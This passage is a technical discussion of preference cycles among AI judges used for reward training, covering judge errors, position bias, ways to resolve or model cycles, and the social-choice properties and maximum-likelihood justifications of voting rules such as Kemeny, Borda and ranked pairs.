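The simplest test is to ask the judge the same question repeatedly. If a judge picks the better response 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a single verdict is wrong 20% of the time, but the majority of fifteen is wrong only 0.4% of the time. More votes should therefore remove cycles caused by random error, though slowly for close pairs, while cycles caused by conflicting standards will remain. In the worked example, a judge that preferred A to D 80% of the time would have almost no chance of voting 14–1 for D, so random error is a poor explanation. Repetition is useful only if the answers can vary. A judge set to always give its most likely answer will mostly repeat the same verdicts, including its mistakes, unless the developer also changes the wording of the question.

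*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* applies a stricter test to repeated votes. If a judge's votes come from one ordering, with the same kind of random noise affecting every item, then a bigger gap between two items in that ordering should produce a more lopsided vote. So if C usually beats D and D usually beats A, C should beat A at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. In the worked example, C beat D 13–2 and D beat A 14–1, so C should have won at least about 14 of its 15 comparisons with A, but it won only 7.

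The researchers ran this test on seven open-weight models, using jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They showed each model every pair in both orders and with four wordings. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the votes were incompatible with a single ranking plus uniform noise, even when the wording and presentation order were held fixed. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

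The result is weaker evidence of real disagreement than it appears. A judge that prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time and A to C 80% of the time fails the test, although its majority verdicts contain no cycle. This can happen simply because A and C are harder to compare. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* also fits a model with several orders, which often predicts the votes better, but one order was enough for 8 of the 28 combinations of language model and task. Some language models needed several orders even for facts, such as Qwen 2.5 14B, which needed the equivalent of about four and a half for half-lives, although these have only one correct order. Several coherent orders can therefore reflect different errors rather than real disagreement. The tasks also differ from comparing responses to a prompt, where the mix of error and disagreement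 may differ.

Another common cause is a preference for whichever response comes first, or for whichever comes second. Whether this bias creates cycles depends on how the program presents the pairs. If a judge always picks the first response it sees, presenting A–B, B–C and C–A produces a cycle every time. Presenting A–B, B–C and A–C instead produces the consistent order A, B, C, which is just as meaningless but contains no cycle for a check to find. Asking about each pair in both orders exposes the bias in either case.

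Xu and colleagues used this method to separate the two causes. GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself much more often on instructions where at least one verdict changed with the order of presentation. Averaging over both orders, instead of choosing one at random, reduced its contradictions by 17–44%. But some contradictions remained on instructions where no verdict depended on the order, so position bias wasn't the only cause. Order affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, which left few for studying other causes. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of contradictions.

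A developer can test for conflicting criteria by asking the judge about each one separately. Zhang and colleagues did this on 100 prompts, each with its own checklist. One version of the judge gave an overall verdict based on the whole checklist, and the other compared the responses on one item at a time. Both versions averaged over five queries and both orders of presentation. Fewer prompts had cycles when the judge compared items separately, but some still did. This suggests that merging criteria causes some cycles and that the judge is also inconsistent on single criteria.

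Telling the judge how to weigh the criteria may not reduce contradictions. One of Liu and colleagues' prompts assigned weights, such as 30% for factual accuracy and 25% for following the requested format. It had the highest cycle rate of the four prompts they used for training.

The tests take too much compute to run on every group during training, since fifteen votes per pair need fifteen times as much as one. A developer can run them on a sample of prompts first. If most cycles disappear with repetition and swapping, it makes sense to treat the rest as errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove valid preferences when most cycles aren't errors.

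### What to do when a cycle is real

A developer can treat the responses on a cycle as tied and give them all the same reward, which avoids inventing a winner. This is often right when the responses are about equally good. For instance, several of the ten programs in Hu and colleagues' coding test may have been correct, and a judge that must choose between equally good programs will produce cycles that need no repair.

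The drawback of treating responses on a common cycle as tied is that one verdict can override many others. Suppose a judge ranks eight responses consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first. That single verdict out of 28 puts all eight on a common cycle, so they all tie. Ties are also wrong for the worked example, because equally good responses would produce a vote as lopsided as 14–1 only about once in a thousand times.

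Selective preference aggregation, a method from Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), abstains on disputed pairs by returning a partial order. This leaves those pairs unranked instead of imposing an order the votes don't support. It suits a stored dataset, because the developer can omit the disputed pairs before fitting the reward model. It also suits votes that represent people, since an 8–7 majority is a weak reason to train a model against the other seven.

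Abstention also has drawbacks. It disproportionately removes close calls and questions on which people disagree, so the reward model learns least about the cases where its choices may matter most. The developer must also decide how much disagreement justifies abstaining. In group-relative training, giving unranked responses equal rewards treats them as tied instead of leaving them unranked.

There is little evidence about how well selective aggregation works for AI feedback. Hu and colleagues used it as a baseline for choosing the best of ten responses with three small judges. It averaged 53.9 across five benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for majority voting and 57.0 for their own method, which combines the judges' votes and then removes cycles. However, the test was unfavorable to abstention because the program had to choose a response every time.

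**Model the cyclic part separately.** Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, train a preference model that adds a second term to the usual difference in scores:

preference for A over B = (r(A) − r(B)) + cyclic term(A, B)

The scores r can express only a consistent order. For the cyclic term, the model gives each response a position in a space where three responses spaced evenly around a circle can each be ahead of the next, like rock, paper and scissors. Together, the two terms can represent a response that beats all the others and a cycle among the rest.

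On RewardBench 2, the combined model scored 1.23 percentage points higher than the best alternative with a small base model (Gemma-2B) and 0.85 points higher with a larger one (Llama-3.1-8B). These gains don't show that real cycles were the reason, because the benchmark mostly asks for the best of four responses, which a consistent order can provide. With the larger base model, a version with only the cyclic term did no better than Bradley–Terry. The researchers also found that the cyclic term may have absorbed some of the consistent preferences, so the model doesn't fully separate the two.

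The result is also hard to use in training, because the cyclic term belongs to a pair of responses and gives neither response its own reward. If the developer drops the term and keeps only the scores, group-relative training hides how little those scores explain. In the worked example, HodgeRank's scores explain almost nothing, but dividing them by their standard deviation gives exactly the same four advantages as the verdicts of a judge that never contradicts itself.

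**Train towards a mix of responses.** A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability so that no rival beats the mix on average. For every response X:

sum over Y of p(Y) × (margin of Y over X) ≥ 0

If one response beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. In an evenly balanced three-way cycle, each response gets one third. In the worked example, the lottery gives C 52%, D 4%, B nothing, and A 44%, although Kemeny's rule ranks A last. Against A, for example, C's small loss and D's large win cancel out (−1 × 0.52 + 13 × 0.04 = 0).

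Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a whole language model. It looks for a model that wins at least half the time when judges compare its responses with those of any other model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery, provided that indifferent people choose at random. They also trained a small model on 2,048 artificial comparisons from a population with cyclic preferences among red, green and blue. When trained with a method of this type, the model named each color about a third of the time. With standard reward-model training, it named the same color every time, although the data did not favor any color.

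This approach is close to ordinary practice. In the self-play method that Huang and colleagues build on, a response's training signal is its average chance of beating other responses from the same model. A developer who rewards raw win rates within a group, without breaking any cycles, uses almost the same signal. As training makes one response more common, whatever beats it wins more often and becomes more common too. But the theoretical guarantee applies to the average of all the models produced during training, so the final model may still be moving around the cycle.

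A mix makes sense if the cycle reflects people or standards with equal claims. It makes less sense if one response is simply better and the judge made an error, because the model then learns to give the worse response sometimes. Users who ask the same question twice may also get conflicting answers. The mix can also be very sensitive to the votes. In the worked example, if B had won one more comparison with A, so that A won 11–4 instead of 12–3, the lottery would be 57% B, 30% D and 13% A. B would go from never appearing to being the most common response, and C would disappear.

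With several criteria, a mix that does well overall can still do badly on one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the model to do as well as possible on whichever criterion is currently its weakest, against an opponent that adapts to the model but stays close to its starting point. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, up from 42.4 before training. A simpler version that always compared the model with its fixed starting point reached 47.6, so most of the improvement did not require the adaptive opponent, which is the part of the method designed for cyclic preferences.

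## Which formal properties does each rule have, and which matter for rewards?

A formal property of a voting rule is a guarantee that holds for every possible set of votes. These guarantees help a developer who can't tell whether cycles in the data are noise or real disagreement, because they hold either way. Theorists proved them for voters who each rank all the candidates. In preference feedback, a voter can be one judge on a panel, one criterion, or one of several queries to the same judge.

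### What each property requires

| Property | Requirement | Meaning for training |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | If every voter prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y. | A response that is better on every criterion earns more. |
| Condorcet consistency | A response that beats every rival ranks first. | The judge's clear favorite gets the highest reward. |
| Smith consistency | If every response in a group beats every response outside it, the whole group ranks above the rest. | A cycle among good responses can't push one of them below a response that they all beat. |
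| Monotonicity | Extra votes for the top response never remove it from the top. | A response can't lose the highest reward because the judge likes it more. |
| Reinforcement | If two batches of votes give the same order, the pooled votes give that order too. | More votes that point to the same result don't change the ranking. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | The order of X and Y depends only on the votes between X and Y. | The model's other responses don't affect which of two responses earns more. |
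| Local IIA | Removing the first or last response doesn't reorder the others. | A developer can discard the worst response without reordering the rest. |
| Independence of clones | Adding a near-duplicate doesn't reorder the other responses, and the copies rank next to each other. | Writing the same answer twice doesn't change how the other answers compare. |

Most of these guarantees still hold for a judge that only compares pairs, because the five rules depend only on the vote totals for each pair. The exception is Pareto, which assumes that each voter is consistent. If a judge votes 15–0 for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, no order can agree with all three unanimous verdicts.

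### How the five rules compare

| Property | Copeland | Borda | Slater | Kemeny | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Condorcet consistency | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Smith consistency | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| IIA | no | no | no | no | no |
| Local IIA | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
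| Independence of clones | no | no | no | no | yes, with a suitable tie-break |

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) notes that every standard voting method satisfies Pareto. To see why Slater and Kemeny do, suppose every voter prefers X to Y but the order puts Y above X. Anyone who prefers Y to a third response also prefers X to it, so swapping X and Y removes the contradiction between them without adding any that involve other responses. Neither rule would therefore choose the original order.

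Most of the entries for Condorcet consistency, monotonicity and clones come from *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987), which compares thirteen older rules with ranked pairs. It doesn't cover Slater's rule, but that rule's entries are easy to check. Slater's rule is Condorcet consistent because moving a response that beats all its rivals to the front can only reduce the number of contradicted verdicts. It is monotonic because extra votes for the top response can only reverse verdicts in that response's favor, which helps the current order at least as much as any other.

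Monotonicity guarantees only that extra votes for the top-ranked response won't move it out of first place. Copeland and Borda guarantee more, because an extra vote for X over Y can't lower X's score or raise any other response's score. Ranked pairs gives no such guarantee below first place. With six responses, extra votes for X over Y can cause that verdict to be accepted earlier and block a second one. Two other verdicts can then be accepted that move lower responses above X. With some margins, X drops from fourth place to fifth because the judge liked it more.

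An example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues shows Borda's failures. Two people rank three colors in the order red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colors 3–2, but red wins under Borda with seven points to blue's six. Removing green, which nobody ranked first, makes blue the Borda winner.

In the worked example, Borda's order was C, B, D, A. Removing A, which came last, changes the scores to 10 for B, 4 for C and −14 for D, so B moves ahead of C. Copeland's rule has a similar problem. It tied A with B, but removing D, which shared last place, leaves A with two wins and B with one.

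Slater, Kemeny and ranked pairs avoid this. Under Slater and Kemeny, the last response adds the same penalty however the others are ordered, so the others must be in their best order. Ranked pairs skips a verdict only when a chain of accepted verdicts contradicts it. No such chain can pass through the first or last response, because it would need that response to have both an accepted win and an accepted loss.

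### Why the order of two responses depends on the others

No rule in the table satisfies full independence of irrelevant alternatives, and no rule that resolves cycles could. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, all by 10–5. Under this property, a rule must order each pair using only that pair's result. If it also treats all responses alike, it must follow all three results or reverse all three, and either choice gives a cycle. Resolving the cycle means overriding one result because of the others, which the property forbids.

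Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1950. With at least three candidates, only a dictatorship can produce an order for every combination of voters' rankings while satisfying Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives. A dictatorship copies one fixed voter's ranking.

The proof starts with the group of all voters and narrows it down to one voter. A group is decisive for X over Y if the rule ranks X above Y whenever everyone in the group prefers X to Y and everyone else prefers Y to X. A group that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Suppose a group is decisive for X over Y, its members rank X, Y, Z, and everyone else ranks Y, Z, X. The rule ranks X above Y because the group is decisive, and Y above Z by Pareto because all voters prefer Y to Z. It must therefore rank X above Z, although only the group prefers X to Z. By independence, this holds however the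 voters rank Y, so the group is also decisive for X over Z. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

All voters together are decisive because of Pareto. Now split any decisive group in two and suppose that the voters rank three candidates like this:

- first part of the group: X, Y, Z
- second part of the group: Y, Z, X
- everyone else: Z, X, Y

The whole group prefers Y to Z, so Y ranks above Z. If Y also ranks above X, the second part is decisive, because nobody else prefers Y to X. Otherwise, X ranks at least as high as Y and therefore above Z, so the first part is decisive, because nobody else prefers X to Z. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeated splitting leaves a single decisive voter. A final step shows that this voter prevails even when some of the others agree. The three rankings are the ones from Condorcet's paradox, so the proof uses the same kind of cycle that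 developers want to remove.

A response's rank can depend heavily on which other responses are included. In the worked example, Kemeny's order is B, C, D, A, but deleting C changes it to D, A, B, so B falls from first place to last. Under ranked pairs, deleting D moves C from first to last. Local IIA doesn't prevent either change, because the deleted response ranked second both times.

### What makes Kemeny's rule unique

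Borda satisfies reinforcement but can overrule a majority even when there is no cycle. Most rules that respect majorities fail reinforcement. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that Kemeny's is the only rule that combines three properties:

- neutrality, which means treating all candidates alike
- reinforcement, which they call consistency
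- a Condorcet condition on neighbors: no candidate ranks directly above one that beat it, and neighbors that tie can swap places

Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement because the number of pooled votes an order contradicts is the sum of the numbers it contradicts in each of the two batches. An order that contradicts the fewest votes in both batches therefore contradicts the fewest overall, and another order can tie with it only if it also contradicts the fewest in both.

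It takes more work to show that no other rule qualifies. Young and Levenglick first prove that only the margins can matter, because opposing votes cancel out. They then break complicated margins into simple ones. Suppose X beats Y by 9, Y beats Z by 7 and Z beats X by 1. These margins are the sum of three batches:

| Batch | Orders that the rule must return |
|---|---|
| X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, by 1 each | X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; Z, X, Y |
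| X over Y by 8, other pairs tied | the three orders with X above Y |
| Y over Z by 6, other pairs tied | the three orders with Y above Z |

In the first batch, the condition on neighbors excludes three of the six orders, and neutrality requires the remaining three to tie. In the second and third batches, the tied response can go anywhere. Only X, Y, Z appears in all three rows, so reinforcement requires that order. Kemeny's rule also chooses it, because it contradicts only the majority with a margin of 1. For more than three candidates, the proof uses a geometric version of this argument.

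Slater's rule and ranked pairs satisfy the other two conditions, so they must fail reinforcement. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) draws the same conclusion for any neutral rule that preserves majorities and isn't Kemeny's. The failure can be dramatic. The first batch below is the worked example, and ranked pairs gives the order C, D, A, B for both batches:

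| Pair | First batch | Second batch | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| D over A | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| B over C | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| C over D | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| C over A | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| B over D | 3 | −1 | 2 |

In the pooled votes, ranked pairs accepts "A over B", "D over A" and "B over C" and skips the rest. The resulting order is D, A, B, C, so C is last in the pool even though it was first in both batches. In each batch, a strong chain of verdicts outweighed "B over C". The two chains ran through different responses, so pooling strengthened "B over C" more than it strengthened either chain.

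Copeland's rule also fails reinforcement. It ties three responses in a cycle, and the tie can survive when the developer adds a small batch that clearly ranks them X, Y, Z. Reinforcement requires the second batch to break the tie.

Kemeny's guarantee applies only when the two batches have a best order in common. Suppose the first batch has X over Y by 3, Y over Z by 9 and Z over X by 1, so Kemeny ranks them X, Y, Z. The second has X over Z by 7, Z over Y by 7 and Y over X by 5, so Kemeny ranks them X, Z, Y. X comes first in both batches, but Y comes first in the pooled votes because it beats both rivals by 2. Young and Levenglick prove that no Condorcet-consistent rule can satisfy reinforcement for winners alone, which would require a candidate who wins both batches to win the pooled vote too. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) shows that five voters are enough to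 create the conflict.

Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, so two batches of noisy votes will often produce different ones, and Kemeny's guarantee then doesn't apply. Borda's guarantee is more useful here because if X scores higher than Y in both batches, X also scores higher in the pooled votes, wherever the other responses rank.

*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) gives a second characterization of Kemeny's rule. This characterization, which H. Peyton Young proved in 1988, replaces the Condorcet condition with Pareto and local IIA, and also requires that all voters count equally. A developer who wants both reinforcement and local IIA must therefore use Kemeny's rule or give up a more basic condition, such as Pareto or the equal treatment of voters.

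### What a near-duplicate changes

Tideman calls candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with them. His paper opens with a class election he won by 13 votes to 12 and 11 after nominating his rival's best friend. Similar candidates hurt each other under that voting system, but Tideman points out that a similar candidate can help under Borda. A candidate's Borda score rises if a slightly worse copy joins the ballot, because every voter ranks the original above the copy.

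The worked example also contains a duplicate, at least in its majority graph. A beats B and C, both of which beat D, and D beats A, so the graph is a three-way cycle in which one response appears twice.

Without C, Copeland's rule ties A, B and D, and Slater's rule has three equally good orders, each of which overrules one verdict. With C, A has two wins and D has one. Slater's rule also has a single best order, which overrules only "D over A". The alternatives now overrule two verdicts, either A's wins over both copies or both copies' wins over D.

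If the judge declared a tie between B and C, as it might with two paraphrases, the Copeland scores would be +1 for A, 0 for both copies and −1 for D, and the group-relative advantages would be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Without the copy, every advantage is zero. In a group of eight with six copies of B, A's advantage rises to 2.0. Agarwal and colleagues use this kind of scoring with four attempts per task, so a single repeated attempt could change the advantages in this way.

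The direction of training depends on which responses are common, even though the judge's preferences stay the same. If most responses resemble B, training favors A because A beats them. Once A is common, training favors D instead.

Some rules are less sensitive to copies when they use vote counts. The next table starts with the votes among A, B and D in the worked example and adds exact copies of B. Each copy loses to A 12–3, beats D 9–6 and ties with the other copies. In the table, "B" stands for B and all its copies.

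| Number of Bs | Copeland | Borda | Slater | Kemeny | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all tied | D, A, B | three orders tied | D, A, B | D, A, B |
| 2 | A, B, D | D, A, B | A, B, D | D, A, B | D, A, B |
| 3 | A, B, D | A, D, B | A, B, D | D, A, B | D, A, B |
| 5 | A, B, D | A, D, B | A, B, D | A, B, D | D, A, B |

Of the four rules that change, Kemeny's takes the most copies to do so. Keeping D above A means overruling "B over D", which adds 3 to the disagreement for each copy. With four copies this adds 12, less than the margin of 13 for "D over A". With five it adds 15, so D falls from first to last.

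Ranked pairs never adds margins together. All copies have the same margin against a given rival, so the rule reaches those comparisons at the same point in its list and treats them the same way. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case* (2009) states the property for whole rankings, which is the version needed for rewards. It requires that the copies stay together in the ranking and that merging them into one response changes nothing else. According to the paper, ranked pairs satisfies this version.

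The guarantee can fail when margins are equal. Tideman conjectured that it would still hold, but *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) identified a small set of cases in which it fails and restored it with a particular tie-breaking rule. Those cases are rare in an election with thousands of voters, but equal margins are normal when a judge votes once or a few times per pair.

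For example, suppose the judge compares each pair once, so that every margin is 1, and the program goes through the verdicts in random order. It accepts "D over A" unless it has already accepted both "A over B" and "B over D" for at least one copy of B. The chance of accepting it is 67% with one B and 37% with five. So ranked pairs is sensitive to copies when each pair gets a single vote and ties are broken at random.

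Exact copies are also rarer than near-duplicates. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the smallest share of voters who must be removed so that everyone left ranks the two next to each other. With four or more candidates, removing one of the two can change the winner under ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and instant-runoff voting, however small that share is. But in data from Scottish local elections, small juries and figure skating, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under these three rules.

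In the worked example, B and C have the same majority verdicts against A and D, but A beat B 12–3 and beat C only 8–7. Ranked pairs places C first and B last, with A and D in between. If B and C were paraphrases, training would make C more likely and B less likely because the judge's votes differed.

Rewards can change even when the order of the responses doesn't. Suppose each response's reward is the number of responses ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. In the order D, A, B, the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If five tied copies replace B, the advantages are +1.87 for D, +1.25 for A and −0.62 for each copy of B. A is still second, but it now ranks above five responses instead of one, so its reward rises from 0 to 4 and training makes it more likely.

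Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, therefore require the whole reward function, not just the winner or order, to stay nearly the same when a response very similar to an existing one is added, such as one with an adjective replaced by a synonym. They prove that the standard way to fit a reward model fails this requirement and that giving less weight to responses with many close neighbors satisfies it. In a case study with AI judges and AI-written answers to one prompt, adding copies changed the standard model much more than the weighted one.

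### Which properties matter for each training route

In group-relative training, independence of clones deserves the most attention, because one model writes all the candidates. However, a developer may reasonably want to reward responses for beating what the model currently writes, which is what the average win rate measures. In that case, six similar responses should count six times. Independence of clones is the better aim if the developer wants rewards to reflect only the judge's opinion of the responses, and not how often the model writes each kind.

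Ranked pairs is one way to keep duplicate responses from affecting the result, but it may not help much with few votes per pair. Another is to remove duplicates before applying any rule. Tideman considered this for elections and disliked it, because a tiny change in the votes could change whether two candidates count as clones, and therefore the result. A developer can avoid that problem by comparing the texts instead of the votes, but still needs a cutoff for similarity. Weighting responses by similarity, as Procaccia and colleagues do, avoids the cutoff.

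Properties that concern only the winner matter less here than in an election, since every position earns a reward. With evenly spaced rewards, the last response moves the model as strongly as the first, in the opposite direction. Condorcet consistency alone would let a rule put the best response first and order the other seven arbitrarily. Smith consistency is more relevant because it applies all the way down the ranking. Ge and colleagues use another suitable form of consistency, pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to return an order that agrees with every majority verdict if one exists. Of the five rules, only Borda fails this requirement.

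Pareto matters when criteria act as the voters. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter and call Pareto a minimal requirement. A response that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another should get a higher reward. They observe that unanimity becomes unlikely with many raters. If voters chose at random, three would agree on a pair one time in four, but fifteen would agree about once in 16,000. Pareto is therefore useful with a handful of criteria but has almost no effect with a large panel.

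All five rules satisfy Pareto, so it doesn't help choose between them, although a reward model fitted afterward can still violate it. It does count against the shortcut of treating all responses on a common cycle as tied. Suppose three criteria rank four responses as follows:

- accuracy: W, X, Y, Z
- clarity: Y, Z, W, X
- brevity: Z, W, X, Y

W is better than X on every criterion. But majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to W, so all four form a cycle, and the shortcut gives W and X the same reward.

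Reinforcement matters when a developer pools batches of votes on the same responses, for example from two judges or from both orders of presentation. This happens in both routes, but more often with a stored dataset, which can grow over months. Votes on different prompts aren't batches in this sense, because the responses differ. Pooling the raw votes before applying a rule is sensible, but it doesn't prevent the reversal shown above for ranked pairs. With ranked pairs, Slater's rule or Copeland's rule, new votes can occasionally overturn a ranking even when the rule gives that same ranking for the old votes alone and for the new votes alone.

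Local IIA is also mainly useful for stored data. Developers often filter a dataset after ranking it, for instance by dropping the worst response to each prompt. Slater, Kemeny and ranked pairs would have put the remaining responses in the same order without that response. With Borda or Copeland, the order might have been different, so the developer has to recompute the scores after filtering or accept that a discarded response still influences the training data.

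## Which rule best recovers the true order from noisy judgments?

If the four responses in the worked example have a true order, the best rule for finding it depends on what kind of errors the judge makes. Kemeny's order is the most likely if errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. Borda's can be more likely if the judge errs mostly on close pairs, and Slater's if the judge repeats the same mistake each time it sees a pair. Even the most likely order can have less than a 50% chance of being right, so it may be a poor basis for rewards.

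### Why Kemeny's order can be the most likely

Condorcet proposed the standard model of voting errors in 1785. It assumes that there is a true order and that each vote picks the better response with the same probability p, which is above one half. It also assumes that the votes are independent. Suppose an order agrees with a of the votes and contradicts d of them. If that order is the true one, the probability of getting exactly these votes is:

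p^a × (1 − p)^d = p^(a + d) × ((1 − p)/p)^d

The total number of votes, a + d, is the same for every order. Since (1 − p)/p is less than 1, each contradicted vote makes an order less likely. If all orders were equally plausible beforehand, the most likely order is the one that contradicts the fewest votes, which is the order Kemeny's rule chooses. The developer doesn't need to know p to find it.

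In the worked example, Kemeny's order B, C, D, A contradicts 33 votes, compared with 34 for the ranked pairs order C, D, A, B and 36 for Slater's A, B, C, D. If the judge is right 80% of the time, each extra contradicted vote makes an order a quarter as likely, so Kemeny's order is 4 times as likely as the ranked pairs order and 64 times as likely as Slater's. With only one vote per pair, Slater's order would be the most likely, because Slater's rule and Kemeny's are then the same.

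Condorcet solved only the cases of two and three candidates. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, reconstructed his general rule for finding the most likely ranking and found that it was Kemeny's. Statisticians often use a variant of Condorcet's model named after Colin Mallows, who published it in 1957. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, describe its voter as comparing every pair with the same chance of error and starting again if the results contain a cycle, so each vote is a complete order. An AI judge doesn't start again after a cycle, but Kemeny's order is the most likely one under both models.

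The model fits the worked example badly. Kemeny's order agrees with 57 of the 90 votes, so the best-fitting value of p is 63%. If B, C, D, A is the true order, the judge picked the wrong response in 12 of its 15 comparisons of A with B. A judge that is right 63% of the time would do that badly on a given pair less than once in a thousand times. Real judges depart from the model in similar ways. Liu and colleagues, whose theory uses the model, acknowledge that a judge's error rate varies with the difficulty of the prompt and from one comparison to another.

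### When close pairs cause most of the errors

In Condorcet's model, a judge is as likely to confuse the best response with the worst as with the second best. Truchon (2006), in *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation*, considers judges who are more accurate when two candidates are further apart in the true order. Under one version of this assumption, Borda's order is the most likely.

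Suppose the log odds of a correct vote are proportional to the distance between the two responses. If the judge is right 70% of the time about neighbors, it is right about 84% of the time at a distance of two places and 93% at a distance of three. This is what the Bradley–Terry model implies when the true scores are evenly spaced. A vote that agrees with an order then counts in that order's favor in proportion to the distance between the two responses. When every pair has the same number of votes, adding up these contributions gives:

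log probability of the votes = constant + (c/2) × sum of (−position × Borda score)

Here c is the log odds for neighbors, and position 1 is the top. The sum is largest when the responses run from highest to lowest Borda score, so the most likely order is Borda's.

In the worked example, if judgments between neighboring items are 70% accurate, Borda's order (C, B, D, A) is 2.3 times as likely as Kemeny's (B, C, D, A). The direct vote between B and C favors B. But C beat D 13–2 while B beat D only 9–6, and under this model the more lopsided result is evidence that C is further above D. Kemeny's rule gives both orders the same credit for those votes, since both put B and C above D.

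AI judges may behave like this, because their errors seem to cluster on close pairs. But Truchon's proof holds only for one particular relationship between distance and accuracy. If accuracy rises more slowly with distance, the most likely order can be Kemeny's, Borda's or neither.

### When the judge repeats its mistakes

The assumption of independent votes matters even more when the judge answers each question many times. With p = 0.8 and independent errors, the 14–1 vote for D over A multiplies the odds that D is better by 4^13, or about 67 million. That is too much confidence to place in an AI judge, which may have chosen D all fourteen times because D was longer.

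Suppose instead that the judge has a settled wrong opinion about 5% of pairs, and votes for the worse response in those pairs 80% of the time. No vote, however lopsided, can then raise the odds that its winner is the better response above 19 to 1, because there is always a 5% chance that the judge is consistently wrong about that pair. In the worked example, the 14–1, 13–2, 12–3 and 11–4 votes now all carry nearly the same weight, while the 8–7 vote still carries little. Slater's order overrules one strong verdict, while Kemeny's overrules a strong one and a weak one, so Slater's order becomes the most likely, at a little over three times the probability of Kemeny's.

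A developer who expects the judge to make the same mistake each time it compares a pair shouldn't rank responses by adding up vote margins. If repeated votes only repeat the judge's opinion, fifteen votes on a pair add little information beyond the first, and counting the pairwise verdicts an order contradicts is a better guide than counting the votes it contradicts. A bias that affects many pairs in the same direction, such as a preference for longer responses, is worse because no aggregation rule can remove it.

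### Which rules are ever the most likely answer

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) examine whether there is a pattern of errors under which a given rule's answer is the most likely one for every possible set of votes. They assume that each voter submits a complete order and that voters' errors are independent and follow the same pattern. Such a pattern exists for Borda's rule, but none exists for Copeland's rule or ranked pairs, whether the aim is to find the whole order or just the winner.

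Their test checks what happens when two independent batches of votes are pooled. If one order is the most likely explanation of each batch, it is also the most likely explanation of the pooled votes, because the two probabilities multiply. A rule that always returns the most likely order must therefore satisfy reinforcement, which means that if it returns the same order for both batches, it also returns that order for the pooled votes. Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and Slater's rule all fail this test. Slater's rule did return the most likely order for a judge who makes the same mistakes every time, but only because that judge's repeated votes aren't independent.

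Passing the test supports Borda less than it may seem to, because the proof uses an artificial error pattern. With four candidates, each Borda point that a voter gives to the truly best one makes the vote four times as likely, each point for the second best makes it three times as likely, and each point for the third best makes it twice as likely. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how reasonable such patterns are. They also prove that if voters' errors need not be independent, every rule gives the most likely answer under some error pattern. The support for Borda therefore depends on whether its error pattern resembles the judge's actual mistakes.

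### How many votes each rule needs

A rule that doesn't always return the most likely order may still find the true one if it has enough votes. Caragiannis and colleagues calculate how many it needs under the Mallows model. Kemeny's rule, with random tie-breaking, never needs more votes than any other rule. Slater's rule, ranked pairs, Copeland's rule and Schulze's rule may need more, but for all five rules, the number of votes needed to find the true order of n candidates with probability at least 1 − ε grows only in proportion to log(n/ε). No rule can achieve slower growth.

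All five rules return the true order when every majority is right, so the proof calculates how many votes that requires. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, fifteen votes per pair leave a 2.5% chance of at least one wrong majority with four responses and a 40% chance with sixteen. Raising the votes to 27 per pair lowers the chance for sixteen responses to about 2.7%. That is less than twice as many votes per pair, but the total number of judge calls rises from 90 for four responses to 3,240 for sixteen.

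This result does little to help choose among the five rules for cleaning, because no cycles are left by that point. The rules differ when votes are few, and then only Kemeny has a guarantee, which depends on the Mallows model.

Borda's rule also finds the true order eventually, but Caragiannis and colleagues can guarantee this only with a number of votes that grows with n² log n. If the judge's error rate is the same for every pair, two neighbors in the true order have the same chance of beating each of the other responses, so only their direct comparison is evidence of which is better. Borda's rule also counts their results against the other responses, which add only noise, and this noise grows with the number of responses.

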